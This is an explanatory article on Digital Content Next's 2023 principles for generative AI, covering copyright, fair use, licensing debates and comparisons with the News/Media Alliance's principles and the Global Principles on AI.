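# Digital Content Next's 2023 Principles for the Development and Governance of Generative AI

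## Who issued the principles, why, and how were they received?

On 5 June 2023 Digital Content Next (DCN), a US trade association of digital publishers and broadcasters, published seven principles on how companies should build generative AI and how governments should regulate it. Generative AI ("GAI" in DCN's text) covers systems that produce text, images or other content on request, such as OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. *DCN's Principles for Development and Governance of Generative AI* (2023) has fewer than 500 words, under headings for intellectual property, transparency, accountability, fairness and safety. Its central demand is that AI companies get permission before they use publishers' work, and pay for it. DCN has no power to make anyone comply, and it wrote the principles as a position to bargain and lobby from.

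### The association

DCN began in June 2001 as the Online Publishers Association. It changed its name in September 2014, four months after hiring Jason Kint, previously head of the sports division at CBS Interactive, as chief executive. In the press release (Digital Content Next, 2014), Kint said the word "online" no longer felt as relevant as it had 13 years earlier. The release also set out five "Trust Principles", so the 2023 document was not the group's first such list. In one of the five, DCN promised to have "a seat at the table" in any discussion among advertisers, policy makers and the press, and in 2023 Kint asked for a seat again, this time with AI companies.

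The association does research for its members, runs events (some closed to outsiders) and represents the industry to advertisers and legislators. Digital Content Next's *About DCN* puts the members' combined audience at 259 million unique visitors in December 2022, or 95% of the US online population, based on figures from the measurement firm Comscore.

In June 2023 Digital Content Next's members included the New York Times, the Washington Post, Disney and NBCUniversal, according to *Publishers' group warns that generative AI content could violate copyright law*, a story in the advertising trade newsletter Marketing Brew. Much of the later coverage drew on that story. In September 2026 Digital Content Next's *Current Members* had 48 entries, several of them divisions of one parent company. Disney was no longer listed, but the other three were. The list also included the Associated Press,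 Bloomberg, NPR, small non-profit newsrooms such as the Texas Tribune, and organizations outside the news business such as WebMD and Major League Baseball.

Executives of the member companies make up the board. As of May 2026, Digital Content Next's *Board of Directors* lists mostly commercial roles, such as chief revenue officers, heads of partnerships and people who run digital advertising, and hardly any editorial ones. If the 2023 board was similar, that may be why the principles deal so much with permission and payment and contain nothing on how a newsroom should use AI in its own reporting.

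Two people, Kint and Chris Pedigo, spoke for DCN about the principles. Both still held their posts in 2026, when Pedigo (2026) wrote *The fundamental copyright question no one is asking* in June as senior vice president for government affairs, and Kint (2026) wrote *AI's promise does not justify using any means to build it* in September as chief executive.

### Training, copyright and fair use

Training a language model requires text, and the open web has an enormous supply of it. Companies gather pages with crawlers, programs that follow links and save a copy of each page they reach. Search engines also gather pages this way but use the copies differently.

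The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) explains the next step in plain terms. The model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The Office illustrates this with the function 2x + 5. If the 2 and the 5 are replaced with a 4 and a 7, the same input gives a different output. At the start the weights are random and the output is meaningless. The developer runs examples through the network, measures the result, adjusts the weights slightly to improve it, and repeats. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text and the task is to predict what comes next. The goal is "generalization", meaning that the model learns patterns that apply to new text instead of merely memorising the old. Models still memorise some of the old text, and can then reproduce passages almost word for word.

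The developer has therefore copied each article at least once before a user asks a first question. In May 2025, two years after DCN's principles, the US Copyright Office released a pre-publication version of its report. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's summary, the Office regards assembling a dataset and copying works for training as generally infringing unless the developer has a licence or a defence. The main defence in the American debate is fair use, which publishers and developers interpret very differently.

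Copyright protects original expression from the moment an author fixes it in a tangible form. It does not protect facts or ideas, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright in General* explains. A newspaper owns the wording of its report on an election but not the result, which a rival or a chatbot may report in its own words. A chatbot's answer could therefore draw readers away from a publisher without taking anything that copyright covers, so copyright could not address all of the publishers' concerns.

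Fair use permits some unlicensed uses of protected work. U.S. Code's *Limitations on exclusive rights* gives criticism, news reporting, teaching and research among its examples, and tells courts to consider four factors, which U.S. Copyright Office's *Fair Use Index* puts in everyday language:

1. The purpose and character of the use: courts look more kindly on non-commercial uses, and on "transformative" ones that add something new and do not substitute for the original.
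2. The nature of the work: copying a factual work, such as a news item, is more likely to be fair than copying a novel or a song.
3. The amount taken: the more of the work someone copies, or the more important the part, the weaker the defence, although some courts have accepted the copying of entire works.
4. The effect on the market: courts consider whether the use harms existing or future sales of the original, and what would happen if everyone did the same.

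The fair use factors favor different sides when applied to a newspaper archive. Copying whole articles for profit counts against a commercial developer. But news is factual, which helps the developer, and a system that can write computer code or translate a letter is arguably a different sort of thing from the newspapers it was trained on. Market harm was hard to establish either way in mid-2023, when the products were months old. There is no formula for weighing the factors. The congressional committee behind the 1976 Copyright Act thought that no general definition of fair use was possible and that each case had to be decided on its own facts.

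DCN was making a forecast when it wrote that most AI use of its members' content "would likely be found" to go far beyond fair use, because no US court had yet ruled on whether training a generative model is fair use. Developers also had a serious practical argument against DCN's position. The Copyright Office's report records the warning that a licensing requirement would throttle the technology, because nobody could realistically obtain licences for the volume and variety of text that the best systems need. It also records the opposing fear that unlicensed training produces material that competes with the people whose work was used.

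### What worried publishers in spring 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It had 100 million users within months, as the New York Times's publisher recalled in a later speech (Sulzberger, in *AI, journalism and the uncertain future of the public square*). Publishers had long let search engines crawl their pages because search sent readers back to them, but a chatbot that answers a question directly gives readers less reason to click through to the publisher's site.

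Marketing Brew reported that publishers feared a loss of site traffic for this reason, and also wondered whether chatbots were drawing on articles from behind paywalls. Subscription newspapers rely on paywalls for income, and a chatbot answer that gives away the substance of a subscriber-only article leaves readers with less reason to subscribe.

Some publishers also believed that developers had trained models on decades of their back issues without payment or credit. Pedigo took the strongest position, telling Marketing Brew that unauthorised use "undermines their business model and is a violation of copyright law". That statement was more categorical than the principles, which use the phrase "would likely be found", and more categorical than the law at the time justified.

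The remaining worry was about reputation, because chatbots sometimes invent information and can attribute it to a real newspaper. Digital Content Next (DCN) raised this in its fifth principle, on content that "improperly attributes false information to publishers". Copyright is of little use here, since a fabricated article does not copy the newspaper's work. This helps explain why DCN asked for legal responsibility for what the systems produce, as well as addressing intellectual property.

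Marketing Brew's story reports what publishers feared in June 2023, but it gives no figures for lost traffic and no documented case of a chatbot getting past a paywall. There was a little more evidence about training, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told the Wall Street Journal that the company had "done a lot with fair use" and had also made deals for content. He was in effect confirming that OpenAI used some copyrighted material without a licence and believed it was entitled to.

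Publishers had mixed views of the technology, and some were already using generative AI on their own sites. The Washington Post had set up an "AI Taskforce" in May, and Jim VandeHei, chief executive of the news site Axios, expected AI to change the media as much as the internet had. Companies with this outlook want commercial terms more than a ban, and DCN's principles reflect the same preference.

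Publishers and AI developers were in contact before the principles came out. OpenAI representatives attended a DCN board meeting in April 2023, according to Kint, who is the only source for this. Marketing Brew did not report what they discussed. The board at the time included people from Fox News, the Associated Press and Warner Bros. Discovery. Individual publishers were also talking to AI companies separately. The Decoder's *OpenAI, Google and Microsoft negotiate the future of journalism* describes early talks in which News Corp, Axel Springer, the New York Times and the Guardian had each reportedly spoken to at least one of the leading developers, with sums in the millions under discussion.

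### Drafting and release

DCN wrote the document with input from its members. It gave Marketing Brew a draft it had not yet circulated to members, which suggests that some companies contributed without seeing the finished wording. The published page has only the byline "By DCN" and lists no signatories, so it doesn't show how many members contributed or whether any objected.

Kint said publishers could use the principles in talks with generative AI companies, with regulators, and within their own businesses. Internal discussions matter because a publisher's terms and conditions, existing contracts and own experiments with AI all affect what it can later demand from a developer. A short common text gives its lawyers and commercial staff the same starting point. Marketing Brew presented the document as a reminder to members about their legal position.

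Kint would not say whether any members were considering legal action. The New York Times, one of the largest members, later sued OpenAI and Microsoft. In June 2023, Kint publicly emphasized payment, credit and getting the two sides to talk. He said publishers might choose to negotiate in many different ways, "but that negotiation should happen".

The draft and the final version became public at almost the same time. DCN's page is dated 5 June, and by 6 June the journalism site Nieman Lab (2023) was pointing readers to Marketing Brew's story on the draft. Every passage Marketing Brew quoted from the draft appears verbatim in the published text, so any debate among members over the wording was mostly finished before a reporter saw the document.

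### Reception

Press coverage of the principles was brief and mostly repeated their content. Nieman Lab included them as one item in a list of links, quoting Pedigo's remark about business models. *Digital Content Next issues AI principles*, in the British trade magazine InPublishing, reprints the full text after a one-sentence introduction. Digital Watch's *Digital Content Next shares draft principles for development and governance* summarizes the principles, but still calls them a draft and wrongly describes the New York Times and Disney as trade associations.

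MediaPost's *News Trade Group Issues Principles To Govern Use Of Content* discusses DCN's principles alongside a report by the business broadcaster CNBC that several large publishers were holding preliminary talks on rules for AI tools' use of their content. MediaPost names the New York Times and CNBC itself as participants. According to its account of CNBC's reporting, publishers feared that chatbots would republish their work without credit and flood the web with inaccurate material, reducing trust in online news. The talks and the principles look like parts of one movement, and another association, the News/Media Alliance, had issued its own principles that April. But nothing in MediaPost's article shows that DCN organised the talks or that the participants worked from its text.

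*Industry Groups Rush to Address AI Concerns*, a short notice from the CDP Institute, was about the only coverage to evaluate the principles. It called them "more of a guideline, really", a passing remark but a fair one, since developers face no consequences for ignoring them.

This coverage is weak evidence of the document's wider reception. Much of it derives from a single story in a newsletter ultimately owned by the German publisher Axel Springer, a DCN member. Marketing Brew disclosed this at the foot of its article. CNBC belonged at the time to NBCUniversal, another member. None of these outlets asked an independent copyright lawyer whether DCN had interpreted fair use correctly. The closest any of them came to including a contrary view was Altman's remark to the Wall Street Journal, which was not about the principles.

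OpenAI did not respond when Marketing Brew asked for comment. General web searches found no direct public reply from any other AI company and no scholarly article citing the principles, though a search of legal and academic databases might find one.

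## What do the seven principles ask for?

DCN addressed the principles mainly to developers, which build generative AI systems, and deployers, which offer them to users. OpenAI is both, while a bank that runs a chatbot on OpenAI's model is only a deployer. DCN also called on lawmakers and regulators to act. In some sentences it restated the law of 2023, in others it asked for new law, and in one it predicted what judges would decide. These differences are easy to miss because DCN kept much the same firm tone throughout.

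### Intellectual property

Under principle 1, developers, deployers and anyone who drafts AI law or policy must respect creators' rights to their content. Copyright law already requires this of the companies. But within two sentences DCN shifts from creators' "rights" to the "value" of their content, which is broader. For example, a rival's report of the same facts can lower a story's value without infringing any right in it.

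Digital Content Next (DCN) makes its commercial demand in Principle 2, which states that publishers are entitled to negotiate and to receive fair compensation when AI systems use their work for "training, surfacing or synthesizing". DCN did not define the last two terms. The natural reading is that surfacing means showing a publisher's own content in answer to a user's request, and synthesizing means producing a summary, explanation or analysis of it. A developer might need an archive only once to train a model, but a chatbot that answers questions about the news needs fresh articles every day, so a publisher could sell the three uses separately.

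DCN argued that companies do not already have permission, because most publishers' terms and conditions do not authorise these uses and existing agreements, such as those for search, were not written with them in mind. It therefore said companies should not crawl, ingest or use the content without "express authorization", which makes this an opt-in rule.

In principle 2, DCN presented all this as a right publishers already had, but in practice it was asking for a new rule. Whether publishers have the right depends on how courts apply fair use. If training is fair use, copyright gives a publisher no claim to payment for it. The publisher could still point to its terms and conditions, but US courts are often reluctant to enforce terms that a visitor never clicked to accept.

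Principle 3 begins by correctly stating that AI uses of copyrighted work "are subject to analysis under copyright and fair use law". It then predicts that most use of publishers' original content, for both training and outputs, "would likely be found to go far beyond the scope of fair use". DCN hedged on how much of the use was unlawful ("most") and on how sure it was ("likely"), but not on how far the use exceeded fair use ("far beyond"). It also made a single prediction for training and outputs, although a court could easily allow training and forbid some outputs. The prediction has had a mixed record at best. In 2025, the first two federal judges to rule on training generative models found it fair use in the cases before them. Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation* reports that the government also took that side in 2026.

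The rest of principle 3 is a request to legislators. Some countries have text and data mining (TDM) exceptions, which let people copy works for computer analysis without the copyright owner's permission. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2023), a trade group for technology companies, listed several in comments to the US Copyright Office. Japan and Singapore have exceptions that require no payment. The European Union has one exception for scientific research and another for everyone else, but copyright owners can expressly opt out of the second. Israel's justice ministry reached a similar result by interpreting the country's fair use law to cover AI training.

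The United States has no such statute and relies on fair use. DCN wanted any exception to be narrow enough that it would not harm publishers or become a loophole for uses that otherwise need permission. The EU's general exception would probably fail that test, because it permits copying until the owner objects, and DCN wanted copying only with the owner's consent. A narrow exception also has drawbacks. Public Knowledge's *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War*, a blog series from around September 2025 by a Washington group that campaigns for an open internet, notes that EU research bodies may ignore opt-outs but that many public-interest projects cannot be sure they qualify.

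### Transparency

Principle 4 contains three requests for rules that went beyond US federal law in 2023. First, DCN wanted regulation that makes developers disclose when their training data includes publishers' copyrighted work. DCN wanted this duty to be "proportionate" and to go only as far as publishers need to enforce their rights.

Some of DCN's opponents on copyright wanted more disclosure than DCN did. Garcia and Rose (2023), in *Comments of Public Knowledge*, told the Copyright Office that developers should publish all their training data except sensitive data, so that outsiders could also look for bias and privacy problems. They thought this would be easier for small developers than writing reports and summaries. CCIA opposed any duty to disclose outside a lawsuit, comparing developers to film directors, who do not have to reveal the mood boards behind their sets.

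The second request is that outputs using publisher content clearly and prominently name the original source, rather than a news aggregator, and encourage users to visit the original. A chatbot that fetches an article to answer a question can do this because the source page is known. Attribution is much harder for anything the model learned in training. CCIA says that with so many works in the training data, nobody can generally tell how much one of them contributed to a given answer. DCN did not say whether every answer from a model trained on newspapers counts as using their content.

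Finally, users should get understandable information about how a system works so they can judge its quality. This is the only part of the principle that would help a reader who doesn't care who owns the content.

### Responsibility for outputs

DCN wanted a clear rule making deployers "legally responsible for the output of their systems". US libel and copyright law could already apply to some outputs, but courts had not settled who was liable for them.

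CCIA would hold users responsible for infringing outputs, since they decide what to ask for, much as the owner of a tape recorder decides what to record. The comparison fits a user who asks a chatbot for the full text of a novel, but it fits poorly when someone asks an honest question and gets an invented accusation. DCN had the latter case in mind when it wrote about false information attributed to publishers.

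DCN's wording is very broad, with no requirement of fault and no exception for a user who tricks the system. It names only deployers, so a newspaper that puts a chatbot on its site would be liable for whatever the chatbot produced, but a developer that licenses a defective model to others would not be liable.

### Competition

The heading of principle 6 says that generative AI systems should not create "or risk creating" unfair market outcomes, which, taken literally, would cover almost any successful product. The sentence beneath it asks only that regulators ensure companies comply with existing competition law.

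Publishers have little power to refuse a company that controls both search and AI if they cannot keep their articles out of its AI products without also losing their place in its search results. Public Knowledge reports that in the US government's monopoly case against Google, Judge Amit Mehta declined to make Google give publishers an easy way to opt out of AI training while staying in search. Public Knowledge was disappointed by that decision too, although it disagrees with the publishers about copyright.

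### Safety and privacy

Under "safety", DCN asked companies to collect and use as little personal data as possible, tell users about it in plain terms, and follow the "Fair Information Privacy Principles", usually called the Fair Information Practice Principles. These date from a 1973 report by a US government advisory committee, and Congress drew on them in the Privacy Act of 1974, which binds federal agencies. Versions differ, but their shared core is that an organisation should tell people what data it collects and why, collect only what that purpose needs, and get consent before using the data for anything else. It should also let people see and correct their records, keep the data accurate and secure, and be accountable for its failures.

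In 2023 the United States had no general federal privacy law for private companies, though some states had their own, so for many developers this would have been a new duty. The duty is also in tension with principle 2, because news articles are full of personal data about the people in them, and a developer that kept such data to a minimum would have less use for a newspaper archive.

DCN added that systems should not reinforce biases or facilitate discrimination. Discrimination in hiring, lending and housing was already illegal. Reinforcing bias is a wider idea, and DCN did not explain how to measure it.

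### One article, start to finish

Suppose a regional newspaper, the Gazette, publishes a subscriber-only investigation of a hospital. One company develops a language model, and another deploys a chatbot that runs on it.

The developer's crawler copies the article from behind the paywall. Principle 2 forbids this without the Gazette's express authorization, and under principle 3 the copy needs either a licence or a fair use defence. The Gazette may also have another claim, which DCN did not mention. CCIA itself points out that US law protects technical barriers such as paywalls separately from the copyright in the articles behind them.

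The developer then trains its model on the article. Principles 2 and 3 apply again, but the Gazette needs the disclosure in principle 4 to find out that the training happened. In 2023 both CCIA and Public Knowledge told the Copyright Office that outsiders had no reliable way to test whether a model had been trained on a particular text. If the article names patients, the privacy rules in principle 7 also apply.

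When a user asks about the hospital and the chatbot prints two paragraphs of the investigation, that counts as surfacing. The deployer needs permission under principle 2 and must credit the Gazette prominently under principle 4. Whether printing the paragraphs infringes copyright depends on fair use, a defense more likely to succeed for two paragraphs than for the whole article.

Another user asks for a summary. The chatbot condenses the article but invents a fraud conviction for a named surgeon and attributes it to the Gazette. Summarizing is a form of synthesizing, so principle 2 covers it, and principle 5 makes the deployer legally responsible for the false claim. Under DCN's wording, the developer is not responsible, even if its model caused the error. The attribution that DCN asked for makes the error worse, because a prominent link to the Gazette makes the claim more credible. Principle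 6 applies only if one of the companies has market power, for instance because it also runs the search engine that the Gazette depends on.

### What DCN left open

DCN did not specify an amount for "fair compensation" or a method for setting one. A publisher could charge a lump sum for its archive, a fee for each page crawled, or a share of the revenue from each answer. By 2025 companies were trying several of these, according to Public Knowledge. The network company Cloudflare was testing charges per crawl, while the Interactive Advertising Bureau's technical arm preferred payment based on how often content appears in answers.

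DCN did not choose a licensing mechanism. The word "negotiate" suggests separate deals, which suit the New York Times better than a small non-profit newsroom. Publishers that bargain as a group can violate antitrust law, and some had already asked Congress for an exemption to bargain collectively with online platforms.

DCN referred to "regulators" but did not name an agency to enforce the principles or propose a penalty for violating them. It also set no threshold for "proportionate" transparency, which could mean a list of every page or a one-page summary. DCN did not say whether a university laboratory would have to disclose as much as Google.

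The safety principle covers only privacy and discrimination, and does not mention catastrophic risk. Six days before DCN published the principles, the heads of several leading AI companies had signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

### Is training fair use?

The Copyright Office opened an inquiry into AI in August 2023 and received more than 10,000 comments. Several commenters argued against the licensing requirement for training that DCN wanted, although they were responding to the Office and not to DCN.

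Creative Commons' *CC Responds to the United States Copyright Office Notice of Inquiry* (2023) summarises one such comment, from the non-profit behind the best-known open licences. It argues that courts have long allowed companies to copy works for technical purposes unrelated to what the works express. For example, courts found it fair for Google to scan whole books to make them searchable. Authors Alliance, a non-profit for authors who want their work to circulate widely, added that an AI system does not substitute for a book someone wants to read. It thought courts should consider harm only to the work copied, not to similar works. CCIA argued that the public cannot see the copies made in training, so nobody reads them in place of the originals.

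Garcia and Rose went furthest, arguing that training does not infringe copyright at all, even without a fair use defense, because it resembles reading and the model keeps no copy. They argued that the image generator Stable Diffusion, at about 4 gigabytes, is too small to hold even a compressed copy of a dataset of the kind used to train it, which contains about 80,000 gigabytes of images.

The arithmetic proves that a model cannot store all of its training data, but it could still store some. Authors Alliance accepts in *On Memorization* (2026) that all models memorise some of their training data. It describes a study, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, in which researchers gave language models extra training on Haruki Murakami's novels and could then extract long passages by more than 30 other writers, in some cases over 80% of a book. Authors Alliance still does not think this should defeat fair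 use, since a passage on its own does not compete with the book it came from. That argument is persuasive for a paragraph, but much less so when the extracted text makes up most of a book.

Publishers gave their fullest recent answer in August 2026, in a lawsuit by authors over Mosaic's language models. DCN took no part in it. Association of American Publishers, News/Media Alliance and STM's *Motion for Leave to File an Amici Curiae Brief* (2026) includes a proposed brief in which the three groups argue that developers copy text precisely for its expression and use it to generate more text, which competes with the originals. They point out that the number of e-books published each month has tripled since ChatGPT appeared, and cite research in which revenue per book fell most in the genres with the most AI writing. This evidence concerns books and does not measure the loss of site visits that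 newspapers fear.

Much of the disagreement is about whether lost licence fees count as harm. If they always did, every unlicensed use would be harmful, because the owner could have charged for it. Authors Alliance's *Markets Markets Markets (Value!)* (2026) gives the example of micropayments for each quotation in an academic paper, a market that some owners would happily create and that courts should not recognise. The publishers reply that AI licensing is a real market with customers. Pedigo (2025) raised a similar concern for DCN in *Chamber of Progress asks for blank check for big tech*, warning that declaring training fair use would devalue publishers' content and erode their licensing opportunities.

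The critics' arguments are strongest on training. Creative Commons and Authors Alliance accept that an output can infringe if it is substantially similar to an existing work, so they are closer to DCN on surfacing than on training. Copyright protects publishers least against synthesizing, because a summary might use only the facts in an article.

### Could developers obtain the licences?

CCIA told the Copyright Office that an opt-in rule would effectively block AI development. Modern language models train on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and much of that text has no identifiable owner. Even the largest companies could not afford to contact every owner, so they would sign deals with a few big ones and leave out small creators and less common languages. Authors Alliance also raised the problem of untraceable owners and could not think of any organisation able to run a collective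 scheme.

Payments might also be tiny. Tech Policy Press' *AI Training, the Licensing Mirage, and Effective Alternatives* calculates that if Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, had paid artists its entire value of about $1 billion, they would have received a one-time payment of 50 cents per work.

Publishers answer that licensing is already happening. In their August 2026 brief, the three associations list agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, among others, and mention collective licences that cover many owners at once. They also dispute the argument about small developers, saying that without a licensing market, only large companies can afford to build huge datasets of their own. Their $7.47 billion figure for the AI training market deserves caution because it comes from a market research firm's report that also covers images and audio.

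Public Knowledge has changed its position on this point. In 2023 Garcia and Rose called an opt-in system "practically and logistically infeasible". In its later blog series, Public Knowledge counted more than 100 deals involving over 700 news brands and concluded that they undermine the claim that licensing is too cumbersome. It now considers voluntary collective licensing worth exploring, including a version in which one body licenses everyone's work unless they opt out. But it has not accepted that developers need a licence to train.

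Both sides have a point because they are describing different groups of copyright owners. DCN's members are few, easy to find and eager to sell, so a large developer can license their work. But copyright treats a newspaper and an anonymous blog alike. A court that required permission for the newspaper's articles would have difficulty exempting the rest of the web, where the objection is much stronger.

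### Is copyright the right tool?

Garcia and Rose also have an objection that would hold even if licensing were easy. They see concentrated power as the economic problem. They argue that a few large companies buy most creative work and can dictate terms to the people who make it, so stronger copyright would mostly enrich those companies. They would rather use competition policy, labour law and a better safety net. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, adds that requiring permission to analyse works could hurt scientific and medical research that depends on text and data mining.

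Publishers reply that licence fees pay for new work. The three associations argue that AI companies need a steady supply of good human writing, and that Congress, rather than the courts, should decide whether there are reasons not to pay for it. The News/Media Alliance prefers voluntary licensing and thinks it is too early for regulators to intervene. DCN also calls for competition enforcement, in principle 6, so it does not rely on copyright alone. But the principles do not guarantee journalists any part of what publishers earn, so the objection about who benefits still applies.

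### Where the critics stood in 2026

CCIA had not changed its position. In the Mosaic case, *Amicus Brief of CCIA, AI Progress & NetChoice* (2026) repeats that training is fair use. It compares the authors' fear that AI will replace human writers to Hollywood's early hostility to the video recorder, which later earned the studios a great deal of money. It also rejects the idea that a flood of new, non-infringing works counts as harm under copyright law. Authors Alliance had, if anything, hardened its position. In a May 2026 post, it welcomed memorisation, arguing that models that retain more are more useful to the people who create with them.

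Creative Commons changed its approach to control over content, but not its view of fair use. In 2023 it favoured voluntary ways for creators to state their preferences. By December 2025, in *Where CC Stands on Pay-to-Crawl*, it was cautiously open to websites charging AI crawlers, with "significant reservations" about researchers losing access and new gatekeepers. Its *Update on CC Signals* (2026) then conceded that stated preferences do little to shift power when nobody enforces them, and that conditional access is sometimes better than none. DCN had wanted conditions on access from the start, but Creative Commons does not want charging to become the default, and it insists that a crawler's refusal to pay should not by itself make a lawful use illegal.

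## How do they differ from other publishers' statements?

The News/Media Alliance, which represents American newspapers and magazines, had published its own AI principles in April 2023. In September, DCN and the Alliance signed the Global Principles along with 24 other organisations. All three texts demand permission and payment. DCN's is by far the shortest and shares much of its wording with the Alliance's. It is more cautious than the Alliance's about fair use, goes further on liability, and omits several demands found in both the others.

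### The Alliance's principles and the Global Principles

The News/Media Alliance's *AI Principles* has the same five headings as DCN's text, in the same order, plus a sixth on design. The Alliance told the Copyright Office in October 2023 that it had more than 2,200 member publishers, from the largest groups to "hyperlocal" papers, and that they accounted for nearly 90% of US daily newspaper circulation (News/Media Alliance, 2023).

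In an April 2023 press release, the News/Media Alliance also defined the terms that DCN left undefined. It gave "surfacing" and "synthesizing" the meanings that DCN's text suggests. It added that surfaced content may come with a cover note that the system writes, and that "training" includes testing a system as well as building it.

The Global Principles came out on 6 September 2023. News/Media Alliance's *Global Publishing, Journalism Organizations Unite to Release Comprehensive Global Principles* lists the first 26 signatories, including newspaper associations from Japan, South Korea, Brazil and much of Europe, as well as two bodies for academic publishers. Five more joined later, two from Spain and one each from Portugal, Sweden and the United Kingdom, bringing the total to 31.

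In the release, Kint said DCN's members had spent decades bringing "trusted news and entertainment" to new platforms. He said experience had taught them that principles like these were necessary for such opportunities to continue. He did not mention payment, whereas Danielle Coffey, the Alliance's chief executive, said developers must compensate publishers for the value their content adds.

MediaPost's *AI Guardrails*, a commentary on the Global Principles, said they "may not have teeth" but could help publishers and governments working out their own rules. It added that the Global Principles, like DCN's principles and the Alliance's, do not seem to cover publishers' own use of AI to write articles.

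### Shared wording

Three of DCN's seven principles, those on creators' rights, accountability and competition, open with sentences that also appear word for word in the Alliance's text. The opening sentence on privacy differs by one verb. Both associations say companies should not be "crawling, ingesting or using" publishers' proprietary content without express authorization, and they describe attribution in almost identical terms.

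No source shows that DCN borrowed from the Alliance's text. Marketing Brew reported that DCN's members contributed to the draft, but its article did not mention the Alliance's text. Given the Alliance's share of newspaper circulation, some publishers almost certainly belonged to both groups, so they or their lawyers could have brought the Alliance's wording to DCN. DCN's shift from creators' "rights" to the "value" of their content would make sense if someone had shortened the Alliance's text, which asks for both respect for those rights and recognition of that value.

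The Global Principles resemble DCN's text in some places where DCN and the Alliance differ. Examples are the statement that publishers "are entitled to negotiate for and receive" payment, the request for comprehensible information about how systems work, and the sentence against reinforcing bias. Other passages, including the one on design, follow the Alliance almost verbatim. The Global Principles probably draw on both American texts.

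| Subject | News/Media Alliance principles | DCN principles | Global Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair use | Does not justify unauthorised use | Most use "would likely" exceed it | Not mentioned |
| Opt-outs | "Not acceptable" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| TDM exceptions | Only for limited nonprofit and research purposes | Must not harm publishers or create loopholes | Not mentioned |
| Training data | Disclosure as far as publishers need it to enforce their rights | The same, but "proportionate" | Detailed records from the start of development; presumption of use if they are missing |
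| Liability for outputs | No shield for deployers | Deployers legally responsible | No shield for deployers, including safe harbours |
| Competition | Unlicensed use by dominant firms is evidence of a violation | Comply with existing law | Comply with the law; platforms must not entrench their power or discriminate |
| Payment for harms | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes, including past harms |
| Existing licensing market | Asserted | Not mentioned | Asserted |
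| Design | Separate principle | Only within competition and privacy | Separate principle |

The Alliance's column describes its web page as of July 2026, which may not match the text of April 2023. The PDF that the Alliance cited in October 2023 had "UPDATED" and the date 20 April in its file name, so there was probably at least one early revision. The April press release and MediaPost's *News/Media Alliance Issues Principles Covering Generative AI Use Of Publisher Content* confirm that the original defined the three uses and required developers to negotiate for them. Neither mentions fair use, opt-outs or text and data mining. The two texts differ on those points today, but this does not show that DCN softened an earlier text.

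DCN's own wording is more certain, because the copy that InPublishing printed in the week of release matches the current page. The *Global Principles on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* have not changed in substance either. The PDF dated August 2023 has the same twelve points as the web version.

### Fair use, opt-outs and text mining

The Alliance says that any past or present use of publishers' content without express permission violates copyright law. Before it wrote its principles, it had similarly told a federal advisory committee in February 2023 that technology companies were using news for machine learning in a way that "does not qualify as fair use" (News/Media Alliance, 2023). One ruling for a developer in a news case would disprove the Alliance's claim about every use, while DCN's claim, which is qualified by "most" and "likely", could still be true after several such rulings.

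News/Media Alliance's *Global Principles on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* refers to "relevant laws" on copyright and "ancillary rights" instead of fair use, because fair use is an American doctrine and most of the document's signatories work under other laws. Ancillary rights are related protections, such as the separate right that EU law gives press publishers over online reuse of their articles. A smaller difference is that DCN said AI uses were subject to "analysis" under copyright and fair use law, which leaves the outcome open, while the Global Principles make them subject to "compliance".

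The introduction to the Global Principles, which DCN signed, makes a more direct accusation than any in DCN's own principles. It calls the "indiscriminate appropriation" of publishers' work an infringement of their rights. The press release misquotes the phrase as "indiscriminate misappropriation", which sounds more like a legal wrong. Peyrègne (2023) repeats the error in *Global Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, an announcement by the World Association of News Publishers (WAN-IFRA).

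DCN and the Alliance are closer on opt-outs than the table suggests. DCN's opt-in rule excludes opt-outs without naming them. Unlike DCN, the Alliance also proposes industry standards that let a crawler automatically detect which uses a publisher permits. The Alliance has continued to oppose opt-outs. According to *News/Media Alliance urges responsible AI innovation by protecting intellectual property rights*, it asked the Trump administration to resist the opt-out schemes that other countries were considering or had adopted.

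The two associations differ more on text and data mining. Suppose a company copies newspaper articles to build a plagiarism detector to sell to universities. An exception for that use could pass DCN's test if it cost publishers nothing and did not enable other copying, but it would fail the Alliance's because the purpose is commercial.

The Alliance also tries to block two ways around its rule. It wants commercial developers to disclose when they rely on datasets assembled by nonprofit or research bodies, so that they cannot benefit indirectly from a research exception. The Global Principles repeat this demand. The Alliance also opposes letting developers bypass content protections through the "Section 1201" process, in which the Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years from the ban on breaking digital locks. DCN covers neither point specifically, though its objection to "pathways"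 for uses that need permission expresses the same general worry.

### Transparency and attribution

The Alliance and DCN describe the duty to disclose training data in nearly the same words, except that DCN adds "proportionate". The Alliance repeated the demand in a one-page brief for Congress, again without that word (News/Media Alliance, 2025). DCN has not explained the addition. It may have wanted to look reasonable to regulators, or some members may have expected to build AI products themselves and face the same duty.

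The Global Principles are much more demanding. Developers would have to record which publishers' works they used and their legal basis for accessing them, going back to the start of development and whatever country training took place in. A developer that failed to keep detailed records would be legally presumed to have used the data in question.

This presumption would shift the burden of proof to the developer. Under DCN's principles, the Gazette, the imaginary newspaper from the previous section, could ask a regulator to make the developer disclose whether it had trained on the paper's articles, but if the developer had kept no logs, the Gazette might never find out. Under the Global Principles, the developer would have to prove that it had not used the articles. That would remove the incentive to keep poor records, but it would also expose a small developer that had lost its early logs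 to claims from publishers whose work it had never used.

DCN's principles are firmer on attribution than the Global Principles. DCN wants a credit in every output that uses publisher content, whereas the Global Principles call for attribution "where appropriate" and leave developers and publishers to work out the format together. The Alliance's version is close to DCN's but adds that users should know when AI has generated the content.

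### Liability and competition

DCN has the strongest wording of the three on liability. It says deployers should be "legally responsible" for outputs, which could mean liability without fault. The Alliance says they should not be "shielded from liability", which would leave them subject to ordinary law, including any requirement to prove fault. The Alliance also argues, as DCN does not, that immunity would give chatbots an unfair advantage over newspapers, which can be sued for what they print.

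The Global Principles ask providers and deployers to cooperate on accountability, while DCN's text names only deployers. The Global Principles also oppose "safe harbours", rules that protect online services from liability if the services meet certain conditions.

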